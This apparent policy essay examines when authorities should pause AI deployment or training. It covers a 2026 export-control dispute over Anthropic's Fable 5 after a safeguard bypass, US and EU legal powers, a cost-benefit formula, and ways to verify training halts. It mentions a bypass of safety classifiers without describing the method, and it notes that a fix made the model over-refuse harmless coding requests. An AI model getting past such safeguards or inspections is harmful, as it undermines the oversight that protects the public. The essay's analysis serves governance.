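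The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had cut off the organisation, a global telecoms company, without any such threat. Another official, quoted by the Atlantic Council, called the June controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

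Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable 5 before its release. Even if that is true, it may settle little, because the approval couldn't have covered a weakness the government hadn't yet discovered. The earlier threat does little for the government's case either, because it concerned who was using Mythos and didn't warn Anthropic that a bypass of Fable's safeguards could lead to the same penalty.

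Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that four House members from both parties had already asked Lutnick for the analysis on 18 June.

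### Anthropic's objection and the terms of its return

Anthropic argued on 12 June that the bypass was narrow, and that it had exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. It said that if the government withdrew every model with such a weakness, no leading company could release a new one. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law.

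By 30 June Anthropic had tested the comparison more thoroughly. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, found the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

This is good evidence that the Amazon report revealed no new danger, although Anthropic ran the tests and wanted that result. It is weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because a method that produced nothing dangerous still got past the safeguards. Anthropic replies that the method opened up only one kind of routine, defensive task, which the safeguards blocked as a precaution. An independent evaluator would have needed to determine whether someone could have taken the method further.

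Anthropic also fixed the weakness by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. As a result, Fable 5 now refuses harmless coding requests more often. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

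None of these promises is specific to the bypass. Lutnick also cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models could fall into the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Another company could not tell from these terms whether fixing a similar weakness would be enough to get its own model back.

### This was a dispute about safeguards

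The argument was over whether Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using its ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. Unlike in a threshold dispute, nobody denied that this ability had reached a dangerous level. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting these weaknesses than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

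Under a threshold like Google DeepMind's, which doesn't take safeguards into account, the bypass would have changed what Anthropic had to do but not Fable 5's status.

The difference also affects how long a pause might last. Anthropic repaired its safeguards in less than three weeks by training a new classifier. If the dispute had been over whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, there might have been nothing to repair. The evaluators would have had to design and run better tests, perhaps with human volunteers, and the two sides might still have disagreed about the results. So the 18 days are a poor guide to how long a threshold dispute would last.

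The case also had no tribunal or scheduled hearing, and nobody independent was responsible for deciding how serious the bypass was. Lutnick's restrictions applied "until further notice". One of the laws he cited allows "interim controls" on emerging technology, but this deployment pause was not an interim measure in the legal sense, because no decision on the dispute was pending.

### How the procedure compares with a doping case

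A runner can look up EPO on WADA's list before she competes and know that a positive test will suspend her. Anthropic had no equivalent because, as the Atlantic Council points out, Commerce had published no criteria for restricting a model. Anthropic believes that people can get around every safeguard now in use to some extent, so a rule against any bypass would catch every company. Commerce must have either had a more selective standard in mind or chosen Anthropic for other reasons, and without a published rule, nobody outside the government can tell which.

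The runner learns from her notice which drug was found and that she can have the B sample tested, but Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no details of the security concern. The company said that day that it had received only verbal evidence from the government and had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. Amazon had told Anthropic about the bypass, and officials had called before the letter arrived, but the company still had to guess which evidence it needed to answer.

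Anthropic had no right to a second test either. It ran its own, and CAISI examined the safeguards, but CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. The shutdown made independent testing harder. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, lost access to the models while testing them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Evidence from outside the department might have helped settle the argument, so a sensible order would have exempted evaluators.

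The runner can apply on published grounds to have her suspension lifted, then appeal to a CAS arbitrator who had no part in imposing it. Lutnick's letter explained how Anthropic could apply for a licence, but the application would go to Commerce, his own department. The company negotiated instead and sent technical staff to Washington. By 16 June the talks had stalled and the controls were still in place, according to Herrera and Nolan. The talks ended two weeks later with an agreement that covered models Anthropic had not yet released.

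An athlete can get a provisional suspension lifted without promising anything about her future career. An authority that can bargain over the terms has a reason to prolong a pause after the original concern has faded, because the pause gives it leverage. A company that needs its best product back is in a poor position to refuse those terms. Nothing in the public record proves that Commerce prolonged a pause to gain leverage.

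The informal process was at least quick. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, while Iga Swiatek, who had a tribunal, a published rule and expensive lawyers, was still suspended for 22. Both sides in the Fable 5 dispute wanted it to end. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, observes that a long ban could have damaged confidence in the whole US AI industry, which gave the government a reason to settle. A smaller company, or one whose absence did not harm the government's interests, might have waited much longer.

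### Legion's lawsuit

The only challenge to reach a court came from a customer, and Anthropic was not a party to it. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and builds it on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June the company sued the federal government in Washington, asking a judge to set the order aside.

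Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, the main US law on exports of civilian technology, and had broken the law on how agencies make decisions. It also relied on a statute about economic emergencies, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion sought a preliminary injunction, an interim measure that would have suspended the order while the case continued.

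To justify the injunction, Legion described its harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that it could never regain the ground it was losing to competitors. CAS had accepted a similar argument when it let Kamila Valieva skate in Beijing, but Legion's was less convincing. Legion called Fable 5 "integral" to its platform in its complaint, yet the model had been available for only three days when Anthropic withdrew it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. Legion may well have lost time and money, but it is hard to see how losing such a new model threatened its survival.

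Legion's legal arguments were stronger, but no judge ruled on them. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, a lawyer at Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

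A short order can easily escape court review in this way, because the affected customers need time to find lawyers and file a claim, and they have little reason to keep paying for the case once the order ends. The government then keeps a power that no court has confirmed or rejected. Anthropic was better placed than Legion to bring a test case, but it was already suing the government over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and it was preparing to go public. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also get faster results by negotiating. Negotiating makes sense for each company, but if they all do it, the law will stay unclear.

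### What US export controls allow

Export controls usually govern things that leave the country, such as weapons parts and advanced chips. The Commerce Department can act quickly by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The department doesn't have to publish a draft rule or invite comments first. It has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. An order covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

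Kessler told the House committee that these letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. No other agency reviewed the June letter before it went out. Skipping review is faster, which would be useful if a model were about to cause a disaster, but it also means that one department can misjudge the evidence with nobody able to correct it.

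Lawyers disagree about whether the power covers the use of an AI model. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. If Anthropic gave a Canadian engineer a copy of Fable 5's weights, the numbers that make up the model, that would probably count. But an ordinary user sends questions to Anthropic's computers and gets answers back, without ever receiving the weights.

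Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a considerable stretch to call this a release. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that having potential access to technology does not count as receiving it. The letter also relied on a regulation about military intelligence users from specified countries, but it restricted people from everywhere.

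Commerce could reply that access might amount to a slow release of the technology, since foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers, a process called distillation. It could also use Rozenshtein's argument that some answers could themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build, for example, tools for cyberattacks. That argument has some force for dangerous answers, but it does not explain why a Canadian lawyer's software should lose access to all the harmless ones.

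Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but he notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access by foreigners. Its members evidently thought that existing law might not go far enough. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The sceptics seem to have the stronger argument, at least for users who have no access to the weights.

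Even a lawful export-control order would be poorly suited to some dangers. Export controls restrict foreigners, so if Anthropic could verify users' nationality, an American who wanted to misuse Fable 5 could still use it. It is also unclear whether export controls allow a halt to training. The June letter did not require Anthropic to stop training models, although it barred foreign staff from using the two it named. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

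### The voluntary review order of 2 June

Ten days before the Fable 5 letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which took a milder, voluntary approach. It told agencies to design a framework by 1 August under which developers could choose to give the government up to 30 days' early access to their most advanced models. The framework focuses on cybersecurity and other risks to national security. According to HSF Kramer, the order expressly creates no requirement to get a licence or permission before releasing a model.

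The order uses a kind of capability threshold. The National Security Agency sets benchmarks that determine which models count as "covered frontier models", but the benchmarking is classified, so a developer may not know in advance where the threshold is. It makes sense to keep some test questions secret, because a company could train its model to pass them. Keeping the level of danger secret is harder to defend, because developers need that information to know what they must avoid.

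Kessler made the scheme sound less voluntary when he told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the route in the June order. Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5 before its release but still faced the controls. Some officials told Axios that Anthropic had failed to honour the order. A developer could reasonably conclude from these accounts that cooperation is necessary but may not be enough.

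In a second example of informal pressure, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in June at the government's request. Sobhan quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". Such a request may delay a model as effectively as an order, and it leaves even less for a court to review.

### What the European Commission can do

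The European Union's AI Act gives the Commission explicit powers over general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission's AI Office has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. But the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

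Article 92 of the Act covers evaluations, for which the Office can demand access to a model. Under European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may then ask the developer to do any of three things:

- comply with its general obligations under the Act;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

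Article 93(1) applies the condition about serious concern only to measures that reduce a risk. A withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate". Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes withdrawal as a measure for serious cases, and the Commission will probably treat it that way. Still, it is odd that the most drastic of the three measures has no specific test.

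Although the article uses the word "request", the Commission can fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. It may hold a structured dialogue with the developer before making a request. If the developer offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Anthropic's promises to Lutnick served a similar purpose, but came out of a private negotiation with no comparable procedure.

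If the AI Office had learned of the Fable 5 bypass, it could have used these powers to ask Anthropic for an explanation, test the model itself and then request better safeguards. The new classifier might have ended the case there, with the public still using the model. That is a fairer way to handle a minor bypass, but attackers could exploit a grave one while officials were still talking. Article 93(1) allows the Commission to request a restriction, but it does not set out a separate, temporary measure for use while the facts are in dispute.

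In its published guidance, the European Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and will use its formal powers only if these are not sufficient. Critics already find this too cautious. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained that Europe had stayed silent about a recent autonomous cyber intrusion.

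The Commission has been more willing to use another law, the Digital Services Act. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation under that act into the social network X, after manipulated sexual images connected with X's AI tool Grok appeared on the platform. That case concerned images already in circulation. It is harder to act on a disputed finding about what a model might help someone do, because the Commission would have to decide before anyone had been harmed.

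## When is an interim pause of deployment or training worth its cost?

A pause is justified when the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the loss it is likely to cause by mistake. If an AI model could help someone carry out a deadly attack, an authority may be right to pause it even if the finding against it is probably wrong. But a pause achieves little if attackers can get the same help from a rival's model. American judges face a similar choice when deciding whether to issue a temporary order before a trial, and one judge expressed it as a formula.

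### A judge's formula for temporary orders

In June 1985 a small manufacturer of surgical staplers told its distributor that it was ending their contract. The distributor sued and won a preliminary injunction, which kept the contract in force until the trial. On appeal, Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, explained how a judge should decide whether to grant such an injunction. Because the judge has to act quickly on incomplete evidence and will sometimes be wrong, the aim should be to "minimize the costs of being mistaken".

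A judge can make a mistake by refusing the order to a plaintiff who deserved to win or by granting it against a defendant who did. Posner multiplied the harm from each mistake by its probability. If the distributor, as plaintiff, had a 40 per cent chance of winning at trial, the judge would multiply its harm from a refusal by 0.4 and the manufacturer's harm from an order by 0.6, and should grant the order if the distributor's figure is larger.

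Posner counted only harm that the final judgment could not repair. The distributor was holding at least $10 million of unsold staplers, and the manufacturer was insolvent, so it might never have paid damages. The manufacturer was better protected, because the distributor had posted a $5 million bond to cover the manufacturer's losses from a mistaken order.

Posner called the formula new but the analysis behind it standard, and cited a 1978 article by the law professor John Leubsdorf. Some judges disliked the formula. In the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, Judge Will called it "intellectually diverting" and noted the criticism that it would virtually abolish judges' customary discretion. Posner had already conceded that judges usually can't put numbers on its factors. The formula is still useful with rough guesses because the decision-maker has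 to consider both mistakes.

In an AI dispute, the authority that wants a pause takes the plaintiff's place and the developer takes the defendant's. Posner's version assumes that the order would stop the harm, but pausing one model may prevent only part of it. The AI version therefore needs four quantities:

- p is the chance that the final decision upholds the threshold finding.
- H is the harm to expect before that decision if the finding is right and nobody pauses the model.
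- e is the share of H that a pause would prevent.
- C is the cost of a pause if the finding is wrong.

The authority should pause the model when p × e × H is greater than (1 − p) × C. This is true when p, the chance that the finding will be upheld, is above the break-even point of C ÷ (C + eH).

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can help amateurs make a biological weapon, and a ruling will take three months. The figures here are invented. If the finding is right, there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody will use the model during those months in an attack that costs $3 trillion, so H is $30 billion. If the finding is wrong, a pause costs the developer $1 billion and its customers $500 million, so C is $1.5 billion.

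| Share of the harm a pause prevents (e) | Harm prevented if the finding is right | Break-even chance (p) |
|---|---|---|
| All of it (1) | $30 billion | 4.8% |
| Half (0.5) | $15 billion | 9.1% |
| One-fiftieth (0.02) | $0.6 billion | 71% |

In the first row, the authority should pause the model even if it thinks the finding is 95% likely to be wrong. In the last row, an attacker can switch to a rival model with the same ability, so the authority needs to be fairly confident in the finding before it pauses the model.

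The last row slightly understates the case for a pause, because honest customers can also switch to rivals. If that reduces the cost of a mistaken pause to $300 million, the break-even chance falls from 71 to 33 per cent. A developer can't consistently argue that rivals make a pause pointless and also that its customers have no alternative.

A developer with a 45 per cent chance of winning might get a pause lifted under the Code's "likely" standard. The formula would keep the pause in place in the first two rows, where the opponent's 55 per cent chance is high enough, but not in the last.

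### Longer hearings and harm that nobody can undo

If the hearing takes six months instead of three, and both H and C double, the break-even chance stays the same. But H and C will probably grow at different rates, since customers who would wait three months may leave for good after six. If C rises to $5 billion while H only doubles, the middle row's break-even chance rises from 9.1 to 14 per cent.

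The value of a pause can also fall as competitors catch up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles about every 3.6 months. These are mainly software tasks, but at that pace the best models could handle tasks about three times as long by the end of a six-month hearing. A pause that would prevent half the harm in March might prevent almost none by July if a rival has released an equally capable model. The authority should then end the pause, even if nobody has learned anything new about the paused model.

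The risk of irreversible harm usually favours a pause, because compensation can make up a developer's lost revenue but can't bring back people killed in an attack. Compensation still shifts the loss to others, such as taxpayers when a government pays it. A small company may also run out of money before the payment arrives.

A developer's estimate of its own losses will often be higher than the overall loss from a pause. Posner pointed out that much of what shareholders lose in a bankruptcy reflects a failure that had already happened, and that the bankruptcy itself adds mainly administrative costs. Similarly, if a customer moves a $10 million contract from the developer to a rival during a pause, the rival gains the contract, so the overall loss is the trouble of moving and any drop in quality.

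### Where the formula fails

An authority needs an estimate of p to use the formula, but it has almost no record of past threshold disputes to base it on. A rough range may be enough. If experts' estimates run from 15 to 60 per cent and the break-even chance is 9.1 per cent, the decision is easy because every estimate is above break-even. If the break-even chance is 33 per cent, it falls within the range and the authority needs better evidence.

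If the possible harm is catastrophic, with H at $10 trillion and e at 0.5, the break-even chance in the invented example is 0.03 per cent. No evaluator can tell that from 0.01 per cent. Anyone who could describe a terrible enough disaster could therefore get almost any model paused, so an authority should require some minimum quality of evidence before it does the calculation.

The formula also leaves out some harm to users. It counts C only when the finding is wrong, on the reasoning that a developer has no right to profit from a model it should not have released. But a hospital that uses the model to read scans loses it during the pause even when the finding is right. This omission matters most when the pause prevents little harm. If the authority counts the customers' $500 million in both cases, the break-even chance in the last row rises from 71 to 94 per cent, while the chances in the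 other two rows barely change.

### METR and Anthropic: a threshold nobody could measure exactly

A dispute in 2026 shows how hard it can be to estimate p. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the version that took effect in July. Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects its models to be improving at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and if AI, rather than an increase in computing power, is a plausible cause.

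In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version it gave to METR. Its central estimate there was a speed-up factor just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it accepted that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

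METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Its estimates, as Brinsa and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, report them, depend heavily on the method:

| Method | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same scores, other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
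| Models from other companies included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the METR team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

The apparent speed-up also depends on the starting point and on which models are included. Anthropic had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which may make the later speed-up look larger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the internal models rule out that reading.

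METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, went further, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models.

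METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. They disagreed about whether the models had crossed the line (p) but not much about the harm to expect (H). An authority that considered only whether the models had crossed the line might have halted Anthropic's research in August to prevent harm that neither organisation expected.

Outsiders cannot easily check either side's case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable fear, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research is unlikely to make AI safer. But an authority deciding on a pause would need to see the evidence, even if the public could not.

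The tests are also becoming less informative. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept its rating of this risk at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. The company then has to rely on weaker evidence, such as staff surveys. METR (2026) criticised the survey in Anthropic's February report for its small sample and framing, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the report's conclusion, because other evidence showed that the model could not automate research.

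### Deployment, internal use, weights and training

An authority should do the calculation separately for each activity it might pause. Suppose again that the finding is about biological weapons and the ruling will take three months. These figures are invented too, and the order of the results matters more than the numbers.

| What the authority pauses | H | e | C | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
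| Public deployment | $30 billion | 0.5 | $1.5 billion | 9.1% |
| Use by the developer's own staff | $1 billion | 0.9 | $0.6 billion | 40% |
| Release of the weights | $120 billion | 0.5 | $0.5 billion | 0.8% |
| Training of a successor | $2 billion | 0.5 | $3 billion | 75% |

A pause is easiest to justify when a developer plans to release a model's weights. Once people have downloaded them, the developer can't take them back, so H has to include harm that occurs after the ruling. If the authority wrongly delays the release, the developer can publish the same weights three months later. Even weak evidence may therefore justify the delay.

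Pausing internal use is harder to justify for this finding, because the staff are few and the developer knows who they are. Pausing training is even harder to justify, because a half-trained successor can't help amateurs make a weapon unless somebody steals it or the developer gives them access.

If the finding is that a model can automate AI research, the danger comes mainly from the developer's internal use of it. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A pause on public deployment would not have affected that model. If Anthropic's staff were using it to build its successor, the authority would have had to restrict internal use or training.

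Anthropic now applies a small restriction of this kind to itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. The rule appears to let staff use the model for other work, such as safety research, so it disrupts much less work than a complete ban on internal use would.

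Two weeks is enough to run prepared tests and stop if the results are alarming, but it would not be enough to settle a dispute like the one between METR and Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a legal wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

### What a training halt costs

Developers save copies of a model regularly during training, so they can stop a run and later resume from the latest copy with very little work lost. The pause still wastes computing time unless they can quickly find another use for the chips. If a run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, leaving them idle for six weeks wastes about $200 million.

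The greater harm to the developer may be losing ground to competitors. Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are seldom more than a few months ahead of one another. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

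According to Lotz, Anthropic wanted time to secure the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developer intends. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

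These steps show that a leading developer can bear a six-week delay, at least when it chooses the timing. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before the announcement and had an interest in looking responsible, but the delay was still a sacrifice if Amodei is right about the race. A delay ordered by an authority would probably be harder to bear, because the order might arrive in the middle of a run, when the developer has already reserved the chips and planned its staff's work around them.

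Delaying a training run until the developer's security is ready also avoids leaving a valuable half-trained model in a poorly protected data centre. If the developer instead halts the run partway, the saved copies still exist, and a thief could continue training from one of them.

Amodei considers a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. This is a serious objection to stopping every American developer for years, but a much weaker one to stopping a single training run for a few weeks, as his own company's delay suggests. However, a halt that applies to only one developer also lets its American rivals catch up, which hurts a company in a close race more than one with a long lead.

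### Stricter safeguards instead of a pause

An authority can choose an interim measure short of a full pause. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold that required them, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. It added filters aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tightened security for the model's weights. Customers could use the model while the question remained open.

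The formula shows why it made sense to act on such weak evidence. In the invented biological example, a full pause costs $1.5 billion and prevents half the harm. Stricter filters would prevent 40 per cent of the harm and cost $100 million if the finding was wrong, mostly because they would refuse some harmless requests. The break-even chance for the filters is therefore only 0.8 per cent.

The authority should then ask what a full pause would add to the filters. The pause would prevent another 10 per cent of the harm, or $3 billion, at an extra cost of $1.4 billion. This extra step is worthwhile only if the finding has more than a 32 per cent chance of being right. If the chance is 15 per cent, a pause is better than doing nothing, but the filters alone are better still. An authority that compared the pause only with doing nothing would take the model away from its users unnecessarily.

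This argument depends on the filters working as well as the developer claims. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it had to revise its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The Fable 5 dispute also began with a way around a model's safeguards. If the filters in the example prevented only 10 per cent of the harm, a pause would prevent a further $12 billion in harm, and the break-even probability for moving to a pause would fall from 32 per cent to about 10 per cent.

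Lesser measures suit other findings. A developer could keep much of the economic benefit by restricting a model to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. It could also switch off one dangerous ability, if it can separate that ability from the rest. For a finding about automated research, a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait would target the danger while letting the public keep using older models.

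### How could anyone check that training has stopped?

A deployment pause is easy to check because anybody can try to use the model. A training halt is harder to check because a developer could restart the run in its data centres without its customers noticing. The developer could also stop the named run and start an almost identical one elsewhere, so the authority has to check what is running on all the developer's large chip clusters.

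*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) finds that many of the ideal verification tools have not yet been developed, but argues that physical inspections of data centres can often do the same job. The paper focuses mainly on international agreements, though it notes that the methods could also apply to companies within one country. Domestic verification should be easier, since a government can order its own companies to admit inspectors.

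Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the saved copy of the model when training stopped and compare it with the fingerprint of the copy from which training resumed. A match would show that nobody had altered the saved copy, but not that nobody had trained a duplicate. To check for a duplicate, inspectors would need to account for how the developer used its computing power during the pause.

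Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which can provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its records show that 65 million of them were spent on serving customers and testing safety. Inspectors would want to know what happened to the other 7 million. They could also rerun a sample of the declared work to check whether the records are accurate.

A dishonest developer could try to defeat this check by padding its records with duplicated work. Honest records can also look suspicious, because repeating the same calculation on a model may give slightly different results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes ways to deal with both problems, detect tampered chips and protect whistleblowers. For a halt at one company, whistleblowers may be the cheapest safeguard, since secretly restarting a large run would require help from many of its engineers.

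Evaluators already working inside the company could also help, because they would probably notice a large new training run. Amodei supports giving embedded evaluators access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. But METR's access to Anthropic was voluntary, and the company could refuse individual requests. Evaluators checking a compulsory halt would need access that the developer could not withdraw.

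Research can continue while a developer's chips are idle. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that AI progress depends on data and algorithms as well as computing power, and examines how governments could verify limits on research itself. Such limits would be excessive for a three-month halt to one run. Without them, the developer's researchers can spend the halt looking for better training methods and make up some of the lost time afterwards. This reduces the harm from a mistaken halt, but also the protection from a justified one.

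A halt becomes harder to police the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between rival countries to pause advanced AI. Each country's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed could reach the most advanced level sooner, leaving the others less time to respond. In one of the paper's examples, the agreement can hold for 18.9 months. An interim halt of a few months should end well before this becomes a serious problem, but repeated extensions could bring it closer. Extensions would also add inspection costs, which someone has to pay even if the original finding was right.

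## What rules should govern an interim AI measure?

An authority that pauses an AI model during a dispute should act on a published trigger, give its reasons in writing and allow an independent review within days. The order should expire after about a month unless the authority justifies renewing it. Anti-doping law has a version of most of these rules, but some need large changes. For example, anti-doping rules automatically impose a full provisional suspension on an athlete who tests positive for steroids, whereas an AI authority should automatically impose only precautions that carry little burden. American lawmakers are now drafting bills that would let the government stop a model, so they will soon have to choose a procedure.

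### A published trigger

An athlete can look up every banned drug before a race, and a developer should likewise be able to know in advance which findings could stop its model. The Atlantic Council wants the Commerce Department to publish, at a minimum, which abilities trigger a review, how serious a problem must be to count as an emergency, how much notice a developer gets, and how it can appeal. Congress would then write these criteria into law.

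People can argue for months over whether a model "significantly" helps a novice. To reduce such disputes, the authority should publish its test as well as name the ability. It could say that a model crosses the threshold if novices who use it complete twice as many steps of a laboratory task as novices with only a search engine. It should also say whether evaluators must switch off the model's safeguards. Developers would dispute the numbers, but before anybody's product was at stake. The authority could still keep the details of the task secret.

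A limit on computing power would leave even less to argue about. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Deciding whether a run breaks the limit takes only a measurement, like a urine test for a banned drug. But training methods improve, so a run just under the limit will produce a more capable model each year. Computing power works better as a way to decide which developers the rules cover. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations only if the company also earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development.

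The trigger should also require a written finding from a qualified evaluator. Under the Atlantic Council's plan, the export-control bureau could restrict a model only after CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, made such a finding. Before suspending public access in an emergency, the government would have to find "broad, ongoing harm". That wording would be a mistake for a capability threshold, because if a model can help somebody make a biological weapon, the authority has to act before there is any harm. The finding should instead describe a serious risk and the evidence for it.

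### Which measures should start automatically

The Code makes suspension automatic for some drugs and optional for others. AI law could similarly treat some dangers differently from others. A finding about biological, chemical or nuclear weapons would trigger some measures automatically. After a finding about cyberattacks, the authority would decide whether to impose measures, because defenders use the same abilities to find and fix weaknesses.

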